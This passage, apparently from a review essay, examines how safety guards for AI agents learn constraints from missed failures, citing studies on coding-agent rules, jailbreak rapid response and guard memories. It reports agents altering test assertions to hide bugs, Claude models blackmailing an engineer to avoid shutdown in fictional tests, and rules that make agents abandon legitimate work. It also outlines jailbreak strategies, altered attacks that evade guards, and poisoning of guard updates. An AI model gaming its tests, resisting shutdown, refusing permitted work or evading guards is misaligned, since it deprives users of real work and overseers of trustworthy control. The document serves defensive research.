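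A theory that is too broad needs a different repair. *Induction Over the Unexplained* (Mooney, 1993) gives the example of using a theory of drinking vessels to recognise cups, which also covers mugs and shot glasses. Mooney's program removes the features that the theory already uses, such as the flat bottom and the handle, and looks for a pattern in the rest. It finds that the cups all have a small volume, while the shot glass is tiny and the mug is large. The final rule defines a cup as a drinking vessel with a small volume. An operator who had forgotten rule 5 could do the same with changes that the guard had blocked, some of them legitimate. The theory would treat them all alike, but the remaining features might show that the programmer had asked for the legitimate ones.

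Mooney tested the program on 289 cases of soybean disease and 226 cases of hearing disorders, starting from theories that were deliberately too broad. After 100 soybean examples, the program was about as accurate as the same kind of learner without a theory was after 200. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because Mooney had derived the theories from the full data, including the test cases, and then deleted parts of the theories. The method also assumes that the missing conditions involve features that the theory doesn't use at all. When Mooney broke this assumption often enough in the hearing data, the program did no better than ordinary learning from examples.

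Even an error-free theory may not lead to the intended rule. Flann and Dietterich tried to teach a program five related chess concepts, using two complete theories of the rules of chess written by different people. One concept was the knight fork, in which a knight attacks the king and another piece at once, so that the king has to move and the knight takes the other piece. Generalising from a single proof, the program learned at most one of the five concepts correctly. It typically learned that one piece gives check and some piece then makes a capture. It missed that both must be the same piece, because the rules of chess don't require this. Rewriting the theory would have helped, but only someone who already knew the concept could have done so.

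Flann and Dietterich's solution was to explain several examples, find the part that the explanations share, and then keep any further detail that is the same in every example. This method learned all five concepts with both theories. It needed 8 examples of the knight fork and 38 of the broadest concept to be right 99% of the time. The extra examples expose coincidences. If every miss so far happens to come from a Python project, for instance, the constraint will apply only to Python.

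Their analysis also shows how many examples this takes. If each of k irrelevant features has a probability p of taking the same value in a later example as in the first, m examples rule out all k features with probability (1 − p^(m−1))^k. For ten yes-or-no features with p = ½, 11 examples give a probability of 99%, and for twenty, 12 are enough. However, the formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of the concept. An operator who discovers misses mainly in Python projects will need many more misses to show that the language doesn't matter.

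### Rough explanations with later corrections

Building a complete explanation can take too long to be worthwhile. FAILSAFE-2, a planner that learned from its own dead ends, therefore settled for quick, incomplete explanations and corrected the resulting rules when they caused trouble. In *On-Line Learning from Search Failures*, Bhatnagar and Mostow (1994) call these rules censors because each one forbids a certain step under certain conditions. The planner also needed a special theory of failure, since knowing how to reach a goal doesn't explain why a situation falls short of it. For a world of toy blocks, Bhatnagar and Mostow gave it 13 rules about conditions that can't hold together, such as a block being on two different blocks at once.

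In one problem, FAILSAFE-2 had to put block A on block B. It got stuck while holding A and explained the failure as A being in the hand instead of on B. It traced the failure to the step of picking A up, so it learned a censor that forbade ever picking up a block from the table to put it on another block, which ruled out every solution.

When the planner ran out of permitted steps, it overruled a censor in one situation and continued from there. After reaching the goal this way, it added an exception to the censor. The corrected version was "Don't pick up a block until its destination is clear," which is good advice. The censors ruled out 56 steps on this problem. The planner overruled them on 9 of those steps, but only 2 of the 9 helped it reach the goal. Even so, it visited only 28 states, compared with 187 without learning.

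In larger tests, Bhatnagar and Mostow trained the planner on one set of problems and tested it on another. On 50 problems with blocks, it visited at least 22,721 states before training and 519 after. On 50 scheduling problems, it solved 24 before training and 44 after. In a world where a robot moved between rooms, it solved eight more problems after training, but the savings in states and time were too small to be statistically convincing. When they added the censors to a planner that was already very efficient, the full set didn't help, and they had to keep only the 25 most frequently applicable censors that had never needed an exception.

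FAILSAFE-2 shows that a learner can start with rules that are much too broad and still do well if it can overrule them and learn from the result. An operator could copy this by letting people override a new constraint and turning confirmed overrides into exceptions. But a planner can safely try a forbidden step because it is only searching for a plan, whereas an agent that overrides its guard may delete real files. In FAILSAFE-2, reaching the goal also showed that an override had been right. In the case of the altered test, the agent reached its apparent goal too, since all the tests passed. If the guard counted that as success, it would learn an exception that permits the behaviour it should block.

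### When a language model supplies the explanation

The builders of these programs had to write their domain theories by hand, and nobody can list everything that might act as a check in a software project. This is much less of a problem with a language model, because when an operator asks why an episode was unsafe, the model can use its training on text about tests and build settings, even if nobody has written down anything like rule 4. But its explanation isn't a proof from stated premises.

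Mitchell and colleagues discuss a similar weakness in an earlier program, ANALOGY, which explained new objects by comparing them with stored examples. It inferred that a cup's flat bottom made it stable, because a flat bottom made a brick stable in one of those examples. Such explanations can pick out plausible features, but ANALOGY had no general rule linking flat bottoms to stability, and it generalised as if the link held for all objects.

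The same thing can happen when an operator turns a language model's diagnosis into a constraint. The diagnosis might be that the altered test was unsafe because the agent edited a test file, broke an explicit ban, or changed a check on its own work without authority. All three reasons are true of the episode, but they lead to constraints as different as the fork and microwave rules that Xiao and colleagues reported.

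A diagnosis can also be plausible but wrong. Someone who saw only the commands that Anthropic's guard let through might have concluded that it had failed to detect the danger, when the usual cause was a mistake about consent. Checking the diagnosis with a second model offers limited protection, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

An operator can measure how often a model's diagnoses are right by testing it on failures with a known cause. For example, the operator can plant a fault, such as a false tool result, at a chosen step and count how often the model identifies that step. For a real miss, the operator can undo the step that the model identifies as the cause and rerun the rest of the episode. If the test fails once the assertion is back to 30, the edit did hide the bug. That result confirms which step mattered but not why it was wrong, because the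 test would fail under any of the three explanations.

To choose between explanations, the operator needs variants of the episode where the explanations predict different results. In the variants below, the programmer hasn't forbidden changes to the tests.

| Variant | "Edited a test file" | "Broke an explicit ban" | "Changed a check on its own work without authority" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the assertion to hide the bug | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
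| The programmer asks for the assertion to be corrected | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| The agent adds a new test and leaves the old ones alone | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

Most reviewers would presumably call the first variant unsafe and the other two safe, which fits only the explanation in the last column. The variants rule out two other explanations that had seemed equally plausible, but they don't prove this one.

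An operator can also ask the model for explicit rules like the five above, and have a conventional program check that the constraint follows from them. This removes errors of logic but not errors in the rules. Ellman points out that when background knowledge is stated explicitly, experts can evaluate it before the program learns from it. Before any agent has disabled a test, a reviewer who reads rule 4 may notice that it leaves out build settings.

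## Do constraints learned from misses prevent new failures?

Even if an operator explains a miss correctly and derives a sensible constraint from it, the guard may still stop few new failures. Researchers have tested learned constraints in several experiments, but these differ widely in how closely the test episodes resembled the ones the constraints came from.

### The same tasks again

In AIR, the incident response system, learning starts with a check that someone wrote in advance. Xiao and colleagues describe a simulated household robot that turns on a television, fills a mug with coffee and pours the coffee over the television. One of their checks describes liquid on an electrical appliance. After the pour, the language model that controls the robot compares the state of the room with this description and concludes that an incident has occurred. It turns off the television, cleans up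 the spill and ends the original task. It then writes a rule about future plans and compares each new plan with that rule before acting.

Xiao and colleagues tested three agents in the same way, including the coding agent whose incidents fell from 54 to none. Each agent added or refined rules whenever an incident occurred.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
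|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser agent | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The aim was to find out whether the rules protect an agent on new, similar tasks. Testing this would have required a fresh sample of tasks in the second round, but all three agents repeated the same tasks in every round.

The agent writes a rule only after a check has detected an incident. Xiao and colleagues wrote 25 checks for the coding agent, 31 for the robot and 24 for the browser agent, using the lists of dangers that came with the tasks. Each learned rule therefore comes from a danger that somebody had already described, and AIR would learn nothing from any other kind of damage, however often it occurred. In a separate test, a language model wrote the checks instead, and they detected 85% to 96% of incidents, depending on the agent. But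 the model had seen examples of the risky tasks, so this still depended on knowing the dangers beforehand.

For the altered test, a check such as "the agent has weakened a test" would have been enough to start the process, but anyone who thought of that check could probably have written the rule too. AIR is more useful to an operator who knows which outcomes are bad but can't list the plans that lead to them.

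### New tasks from the same source

Dai and Wang's AgentGuard comes closer to testing whether learned constraints prevent new failures, because the agent faced tasks that weren't used to learn the rules. The researchers turned each of 461 confirmed failures by coding agents into a candidate rule with the five fields from the altered-test example (When, DoNot, Unless, Instead and ApplyAt). They then merged the candidates into 15 rules, letting a broad rule absorb a narrow one only if it blocked no additional legitimate work. One of the 15 forbids weakening a failing check unless the task calls for that change, which is close to the constraint that the five-rule theory produced from a single miss.

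Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other tasks. Each task had several steps of ordinary work and one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without. A run counted as abnormal if the agent went beyond the task, damaged the project, recovered unsafely from an error or reported something the evidence didn't support.

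| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused, skipped or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal behaviour fell sharply, and the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 33 to 52 percentage points). Full success rose much less, by 13 points (interval: 5 to 22). The fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, unlike the rise in over-refusal.

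The counts help to explain the difference. Without the rules, 93 runs were free of abnormal behaviour, and 65 of those were full successes. With the rules, 220 runs were free of it, but only 105 of those were full successes. The share of clean runs that were full successes therefore fell from 70% to 48%. In many runs the agent had stopped doing something wrong without finishing the job. The reviewers also judged what the rules had done in each run. They credited the rules with preventing an abnormal action in 129 runs, but in 29 of those the rules also led the agent to leave legitimate work undone. In another 25 runs the rules led it to leave legitimate work undone and prevented no abnormal action. In seven, they led to abnormal behaviour that the agent had not shown without them.

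Without the rules, abnormal behaviour occurred on 74 of the 100 tasks. The rules eliminated it on 41 of these, but it still occurred on the other 33 and appeared on three tasks where it hadn't occurred before. The published counts don't show whether the 33 persistent failures happened because no rule covered them or because the agent read the right rule and broke it, which was possible because the rules were only instructions. More seed cases might help if a rule was missing, but if the agent broke a rule, the operator needs something that can block the action, such as the gate that Dhuri tested.

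Most of the 100 test tasks probably had close relatives in the training set. Both sets came from a collection that Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) built in *ABTest* from 400 failures reported by users of coding agents. They extracted 47 patterns of work and 128 types of action from the reports, then combined compatible pairs into 647 tasks in a single open-source project. Dai and Wang made sure that no task appeared in both sets, but different tasks can share a pattern of work or a type of action, and the 282 training tasks averaged about six per pattern.

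The failures in the training data came from three coding agents made by different companies, so the rules that helped Claude Code were probably learned partly from the other two agents' mistakes. But every test task contained a planted problem, and some agent had already failed each one. The 69% is therefore not an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves in ordinary work. The experiment also doesn't measure how often the rules would interfere when nothing is wrong.

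The reviewers could also tell which runs had used the rules, since the rules appeared in the logs. Their high agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but three people with the same expectations can agree and still be too lenient towards the guarded runs. I doubt that such leniency explains a difference of 42 points, though it might explain a good part of the 13-point gain in full success.

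### Would the failures have stopped anyway?

Dai and Wang compared their learned rules only with no rules, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as rules selected by experts. Perhaps any page of instructions makes an agent proceed more carefully. Zhang and colleagues measured task performance rather than safety, however, so their finding may not apply to safety rules. A third group of runs, using 15 rules not derived from the recorded failures, would have shown how much learning contributed.

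The same doubt applies to single fixes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 failures over six weeks by AI agents that edited a personal collection of notes and scripts. After the fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in eight. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown. These figures understate how well learned constraints work, because 57 of the 118 fixes only corrected a document and created no constraint.

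Outdated documentation, the most common kind of failure, is a more revealing case. On 24 September Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added an automatic check for files that have to change together. The next problem was documents that gave the wrong number of scripts, and new checks for those followed on 3 October. After that, the problem was references to scripts that had been renamed or removed, and another fix followed on 9 October. Five days later, two audits by language models found 38 more outdated statements. Each check stopped the pattern it described, but a different form of the same problem appeared within one to nine days.

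Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five old failures by restoring the project to its state just before each fix and giving an agent the original task, three times without the fix and three times with only the fix added. The agent declined one task in all six runs because of an unrelated rule about deadlines. On another task, where the fix was a check, it left outdated numbers in the documentation in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two runs it completed with the check.

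The other three failures didn't happen in any run, with or without the fix. Someone who only compared failure counts before and after the fixes would have credited the fixes. The agent was using a different model from the ones that originally failed, which may be why the failures disappeared, but the replays may also have lacked whatever triggered them the first time. The evidence is limited, with three runs per condition and one person's files, but all 30 runs took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55. An operator could use the same method to check whether an agent still alters the assertion when the new constraint is switched off.

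### Altered versions of a known attack

The failures discussed so far have mostly been agents' own mistakes. But some misses happen because a person is trying to get past the guard, and that person can change tactics once the guard has learned. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model produce harmful content it would normally refuse to produce. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked in *Rapid Response* whether a guard could learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from one example.

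The guard was a separate language model that checked each prompt before the main model answered it. For each of six known attack strategies, Peng and colleagues assumed that the guard's operators had seen one successful example. Another language model summarised the strategy behind that example and wrote about 1,000 new attacks that used it for other harmful requests. The researchers retrained the guard on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts, then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

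They tested the guard on new attacks that used the same six strategies and on altered versions of those strategies, like those an attacker might try after a first failure. Averaged over three main models, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for the familiar strategies and by 93.6% for the altered versions. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before retraining, about 4 would still succeed if they used a familiar strategy and about 64 if they used an altered one, so altering the strategy left an attacker with about 16 times as many successes.

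Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the guard was retrained only on copies of the observed examples, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it was retrained on the full set of variants. The variants keep the attack's strategy but change the request, so incidental details drop out of what the guard learns, as in explanation-based learning. The method worked even though the language model sometimes wrote variants that didn't follow the original strategy.

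Peng and colleagues also compared ways to retain what a guard learns from attacks, including retraining, which Kim and colleagues' comparison of cases and policies left out. One alternative used text patterns that matched the observed attacks. Another stored the attacks and showed the guard the five most similar ones with each new prompt. After a single example of each attack strategy, the text patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the stored attacks did. Retraining worked best against both familiar and altered attacks. It only slightly increased refusals of ordinary queries, although this may be partly because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test queries.

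Even the altered attacks used the six strategies that the guard had learned about, so the experiment can't show how the guard would do against a new strategy. Peng and colleagues also assume that someone finds out about a successful attack soon afterwards. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

Later guards repeat this cycle as new attacks arrive. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that updates itself when a detector flags an input as unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) presents a guard in commercial use that retrains on each new threat found in its traffic. It scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on published attacks it had never trained on, though these used the same methods as attacks it was learning to block. In the same comparison, AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 on a new category of misinformation.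 Those inputs looked ordinary, so its detector did not flag them and the guard never learned from them. AIR has the same weakness when an incident matches none of its checks.

Attackers can also target the updates. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), an attacker who corrupts a small share of the training examples can make the retrained guard let harmful requests through.

### Training on cases or on reasons

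None of these experiments deliberately trained on one kind of failure and tested on another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, did something close to that, but it studied a language model's own conduct rather than a separate guard. In earlier tests built on fictional dilemmas, Claude models had sometimes pursued a goal by unethical means, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper compared several kinds of training that might prevent this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option after training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

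| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same type | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

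The second and third rows are the most useful comparison, because the dilemmas were of the same type and the model in the examples behaved well in both. In the better set, the model more often discussed why the harmful option was wrong, when it might otherwise have ignored that option. To get these answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. The results were similar when they repeated part of the comparison with equal numbers of examples.

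The advice in the last row resembles the tests less. A person describes a difficult situation and Claude helps them think it through, so Claude isn't the one tempted to break the rules and has no tools to break them with. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of harmful behaviour. These results depended on the content of the advice as well as its topic. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When they left out that step, the trained model still chose the harmful option in 19% of runs.

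Training directly on dilemmas like the tests also lowered the rate of harmful choices on the tests without a matching improvement on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because much of the problem remains but the developer has lost a way to detect it. An operator could make the same mistake by training a guard on altered assertions and then testing it only on altered assertions.

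To produce the advice, the researchers started with a general description of the behaviour that worried them, rather than with individual recorded misses, and had a model derive principles and new situations from the constitution. They had learned from the failures which part of the training was insufficient. A miss plays much the same role in explanation-based learning.

It seems reasonable to try this with a guard, by training it on explanations of why past episodes were unsafe as well as on the verdicts. But a guard has to judge another system's actions, often without knowing what the user has permitted. Understanding better why tests matter won't tell it whether the programmer asked for a particular test to be changed. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in training that encourages it. Altering a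 test so that it passes is a standard example of that behaviour.

### The same kind of failure and other kinds

Whether a new failure counts as the same kind as an old one depends on how you describe the old one. The documentation checks failed to stop further forms of a failure that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi classed as a single kind, while Peng and colleagues' guard blocked most deliberately altered attacks. In the table, failures count as the same kind if they came from the same collection of tasks, the same attack strategy or the same type of dilemma. By that definition, there is good evidence that learning helps against failures of the same kind, though some of it comes from repeated tasks. The evidence for other kinds comes almost entirely from training a model's own behavior, and I know of no reason to assume that a list of learned rules would carry over equally well.

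| Study | Same kind of failure | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Incidents across the three agents fell from 129 to 12 to 2, on repeated tasks | Not tested; no rule without a check written in advance |
| Dai and Wang | Abnormal runs fell from 69.0% to 26.7% on new tasks from the same collection | Not tested separately |
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | One check stopped a repeated failure in both completed runs; other forms of outdated documentation kept appearing | Not tested |
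| Peng and colleagues | Attack success fell by 99.6%, or by 93.6% for altered versions | Not tested; the guard had seen an example of every strategy |
| Kutasov and colleagues (a model's own conduct) | Harmful choices fell from 22% to 15% with cases alone, and to about 3% with reasons | Training on advice cut harmful choices to about 1% and did best on a broader assessment |

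## When does a learned constraint forbid too much?

A guard that blocked every action would never repeat a miss, but it would also stop all useful work. The record of misses wouldn't show this, because every miss is an example of something the guard should have blocked. Dai and Wang's rules had a milder form of the same problem, causing the coding agent to leave legitimate work undone in 19.3% of runs. The limit of a constraint has to come from a source other than the misses, such as legitimate episodes that the constraint must leave alone or knowledge that the operator already had.

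### Why more misses don't help

Suppose an operator has found two misses. One is the altered test. In the other, an agent on a different project deleted an assertion after its code failed it. The table lists six possible constraints, each covering everything the one above it covers. The first two verdict columns are for the misses and the other three are for legitimate episodes.

| The guard blocks | Altered test | Deleted assertion | Correction that the programmer asked for | New test | Edit to the source code |
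|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrequested change of this 30 to 29 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Any unrequested change to an existing assertion | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Any change to an existing assertion | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Any change to a test file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Any change to a file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
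| Any action | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The first constraint fails because it allows the second miss. The other five, including the one that blocks everything, forbid both misses. Further misses might eliminate more constraints from the top of the table, but only the legitimate episodes can eliminate constraints from the bottom. Here they leave just the second constraint.

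The same problem arises in the study of how people learn languages. A child hears mostly correct sentences and is seldom told which sentences are wrong. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) quotes E. Mark Gold, who founded the mathematical study of this problem in the 1960s, as pointing out that if a learner guesses too large a language, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong". *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) cites a 1987 proof by Natarajan that a learner can't learn even half-planes, each of which is everything on one side of a straight line, from positive examples alone. Points inside a half-plane don't show how far beyond them the line lies. Similarly, if a guard has wrongly let agents delete 400 files and then 900, the operator knows that 400 is too many but not whether 5 would be.

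Prior knowledge can supply the missing limit. The five-rule theory of the altered test did so, because its last rule allows any change requested in the task. A more general kind of prior knowledge is a preference for simplicity. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, 2013) reviews formal results showing that a learner can succeed with correct sentences alone if it favours the simplest encoding of what it hears. The learner adds the length of the rule to the length of the data when described using that rule. "Block everything" is a very short rule, but it doesn't shorten the description of the misses, because it doesn't help predict which ones to expect.

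This works because missing evidence can be informative. Suppose unrequested changes to assertions make up one sixteenth of all changes to test files. If every change to a test file were unsafe, and the misses were a random sample of those changes, the chance of five misses all being unrequested changes to assertions would be (1/16)⁵, about one in a million. Five such misses would therefore be strong evidence for the narrower constraint. Under mild assumptions of this sort, *Identification of Probabilities* reaches a much more hopeful conclusion than Gold's. But an operator's misses aren't a random sample of unsafe episodes, so the operator can't infer much from what is absent from them.

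Legitimate examples are a safer basis, and some are much more useful than others. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), models that process images and text had to work out a concept from one picture that fits it and a few that don't. In one problem, the fitting picture is a horse with the texture of snake scales and the pattern of a cow, so the concept could be the shape, the texture or the pattern. The pictures that don't fit include a squirrel with the same texture, which rules out texture, and a camel with the same pattern, which rules out pattern. The models improved only when they had both kinds of picture. With just one kind, none achieved a balanced accuracy above 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

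The squirrel and the camel are informative because they share a feature with the horse. In the table above, the correction that the programmer asked for is informative for the same reason. It looks almost exactly like the altered test, and it rules out a constraint that the new test and the source edit do not rule out.

### Narrow rules where verdicts conflict

LiSA, the guard that Kim and colleagues built, gets its examples of legitimate actions from its own false alarms. It consists of a fixed language model, which allows or refuses each action, and a memory that grows. At the end of each day, the guard receives corrections for actions it wrongly allowed or refused. A second language model turns these corrections into at most three broad policies, such as one that people in confidential roles may share general or public information.

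A broad policy can cover cases that need different verdicts. LiSA therefore also groups similar past cases and looks for groups that contain both verdicts. In one such group, the cases involved telling someone that a man named Ben had attended a public lecture. Sharing this was mostly appropriate when the event was an ordinary lecture or an interfaith dialogue, and mostly inappropriate when it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. For each mixed group, LiSA writes a pair of local rules that name the differences between the two kinds of case.

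Kim and colleagues show why it makes sense to do this only for mixed groups. Suppose a broad policy covers 200 of every 1,000 actions, and the guard should block 150 of those 200. If the guard gives all 200 the same verdict, it will get at least 50 wrong, and narrower rules can save at most those 50. In general, if a policy covers a share p of all actions and the guard should block a share η of those, narrower rules can reduce the overall error rate by at most

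p × min(η, 1 − η)

which is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 in this example. If the guard should block all 200, there is nothing to gain.

### A gate for weak evidence

LiSA also keeps a broad policy out of use until it has enough evidence. For each policy, it counts the reports that support it (s) and the reports that contradict it (c). The guard may use the policy only if

Q₀.₀₅(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)) ≥ 0.55

The beta distribution describes how accurate the policy might be, given the reports and an initial assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Q₀.₀₅ is its 5% quantile, which the true accuracy has a 95% probability of exceeding. With s supporting reports and no contradictions, Q₀.₀₅ equals 0.05^(1/(s + 1)). Four supporting reports give 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.549, so the policy just fails. Five give 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.607, so it passes. A policy needs about seven supporting reports if there is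 one contradiction and about nine if there are two.

LiSA's formula gives a policy with one supporting report a score of 0.22 and a policy with 100 a score of 0.97. A simpler gate that used only the policy's record so far, s/(s + c), would give both a score of 1.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on simulated streams of cases from three benchmarks. Two were about privacy and supplied 50 cases a day for ten days. The third, AgentHarm, consists of harmful and harmless tasks for agents and supplied 60 cases a day for five days. After each day, the researchers tested the guard on cases it never learned from. They repeated the experiment with 10% and 20% of the corrections flipped to the wrong verdict. The table gives the average F1 on the last day, including for the two simpler methods from the earlier comparison of stored cases with policies.

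| Guard | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guard, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad policies, no gate or local rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad policies apply both lessons and mistakes more widely than stored cases do. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, broad policies kept only a third of their improvement over the fixed guard, while stored cases kept about 60%. LiSA kept almost 70% of a larger improvement.

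The local rules mainly correct policies that forbid too much, while the gate mainly protects the guard from bad reports. With correct reports, removing the local rules cut F1 from 0.962 to 0.931, but removing the gate cut it only to 0.959. With 20% of reports flipped, removing the gate cut F1 from 0.917 to 0.854, and replacing it with the simpler gate cut it to 0.883. The quality of the model that writes the policies matters about as much as the local rules or the gate. With a weaker model, F1 with correct reports fell from 0.962 to 0.915.

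However, the gate is less strict than it looks. When LiSA creates a policy, it counts every correction from that day with the same verdict as support, whatever the correction was about. Suppose the guard's only mistakes one day were allowing the altered test and four actions that had nothing to do with tests. A new policy about altered tests would start with five supporting reports and pass the gate at once. The local rules have no gate, and a single case with the opposite verdict makes a group count as mixed, so one mistaken report can create an exception.

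When the gate does work as intended, it delays protection. If the altered test were the only mistake that day, the guard would ignore the new policy because only one report would support it. If an operator raised the threshold to 0.8 to reduce over-refusal, the policy would need 13 supporting reports and no contradictions before it took effect. That delay might be reasonable for a common and minor failure, but not for one as severe as a deleted database. Kim and colleagues let the operator set separate thresholds for policies that block and policies that allow, but they didn't show that this reliably controls the balance between blocking too much and allowing too much. An operator might also want a lower threshold for severe failures, which LiSA doesn't offer.

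The simulation also gives the guard a correction for every mistake. A live guard would receive far fewer corrections, especially for actions it wrongly blocked, because those actions never ran.

### Pairing each danger with a harmless neighbour

LiSA can write a local rule only after it has received corrections in both directions for similar cases. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this wait by teaching its guard with pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. A language model uses each pair to write or revise a memory entry that states when to block and when to allow. Under an entry about weapons, for example, the guard should block requests for operational detail disguised as fiction or research, and allow brainstorming about defensive safety measures.

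Membrane files each entry by the attack's strategy rather than its topic, much as CHEF filed a failed strawberry soufflé under liquid as well as strawberries. When a request arrives, Membrane retrieves the most similar entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to decide.

Choi and colleagues tested the guard, Membrane, on 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones from AgentHarm, using six jailbreak methods to disguise the harmful tasks. Membrane refused 7% to 14% of the harmless tasks, depending on the method, compared with 28% to 85% for four earlier guards. Part of that gap is because Membrane is more permissive in general. When the jailbreak used persuasion, Membrane let through 53% of the harmful tasks, while one earlier guard let through 36% but refused 52% of the harmless ones.

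A second experiment separates the effect of the pairs from the effect of a permissive guard. Choi and colleagues started with a guard that had no memory and added one part of the design at a time. The table shows the results on AgentHarm, averaged over the six jailbreak methods and the undisguised tasks.

| What the memory holds | Harmful tasks let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
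| Nothing | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Past requests with their verdicts | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Entries with conditions for blocking only | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Entries with a field for allowing as well | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| The same entries, written from pairs | 22.3% | 13.2% |

Entries that described only dangers halved the number of harmful tasks that got through, but nearly doubled the refusals of harmless ones. Adding a field for exceptions reduced these refusals only when the model that wrote the entries had a harmless example to put in it. Rules like Dai and Wang's also have a field for exceptions, called "Unless", and a language model that has seen only the failure has to guess what belongs there.

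In *SafeHarbor*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a different guard. For each harmful episode, their program looks up the three most similar episodes in a collection of 13,793 harmless ones, and a language model writes a prohibition and an exemption together. In a test with a small model, the guard refused 9.1% of harmless tasks with the exemptions and 25.0% without them. But the exemptions also made it refuse fewer harmful tasks, 89.2% instead of 94.3%.

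Liu and colleagues also tried giving models only a list of 14 risk categories. With the list, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every harmful task, up from 58% without it, and 88% of the harmless ones, up from 50%. Two smaller models given the same list refused fewer than 5% of the harmless tasks, but they also missed many of the harmful ones. How broadly a model applies a bare prohibition evidently depends on the model. Membrane's results also varied by model. When Choi and colleagues repeated their test with four other models, the guard refused between 11% and 48% of harmless tasks.

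### How far the pairs carry over

To test whether an entry helps against other kinds of attack, Choi and colleagues filled the memory using one jailbreak method and evaluated the guard on the others. They scored it with an F1 that combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests allowed. On average, the guard kept 87% of its score on a benchmark of chat requests (80.8 instead of 92.8) and 88% on AgentHarm (69.5 instead of 79.0).

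These figures come from attacks that mostly use strategies the designers already knew about. Membrane sorts entries into eight categories, such as persuasion, an assumed persona, or a request split into innocent-looking pieces, and puts anything else in a ninth called "other", with a short free-text description. All eight describe ways a person might try to get a harmful request past a guard. The altered test involves no such person, because the programmer made a reasonable request and the agent took a shortcut. An entry about it would probably end up under "other", where the filing system helps least. The designers intend to create a new category if many similar entries collect there, but somebody has to notice the pattern first.

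In another experiment, the guard encountered a jailbreak method missing from its memory and learned from it while in use. The guard improved in 11 of 12 trials. On AgentHarm, the share of harmful persuasion tasks it let through fell from 74% to about 35%. But the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from 5% to 17%, and refusals rose at least slightly in 11 of the 12 trials. Pairs reduce over-generalisation, but a guard that learns from them still tends to become stricter.

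Whether the operator stores the lesson in a memory or retrains the guard on it also affects how many attacks and harmless requests the guard blocks. Choi and colleagues retrained the same guard model on the pairs they had used to fill the memory, again leaving out one jailbreak method. On the chat benchmark, the retrained guard let through about 1% of attacks that used the missing method, while the guard with a memory that kept learning let through about 13%. However, the retrained guard refused 18% to 20% of harmless requests, compared with 4% to 5% for the guard with a memory.

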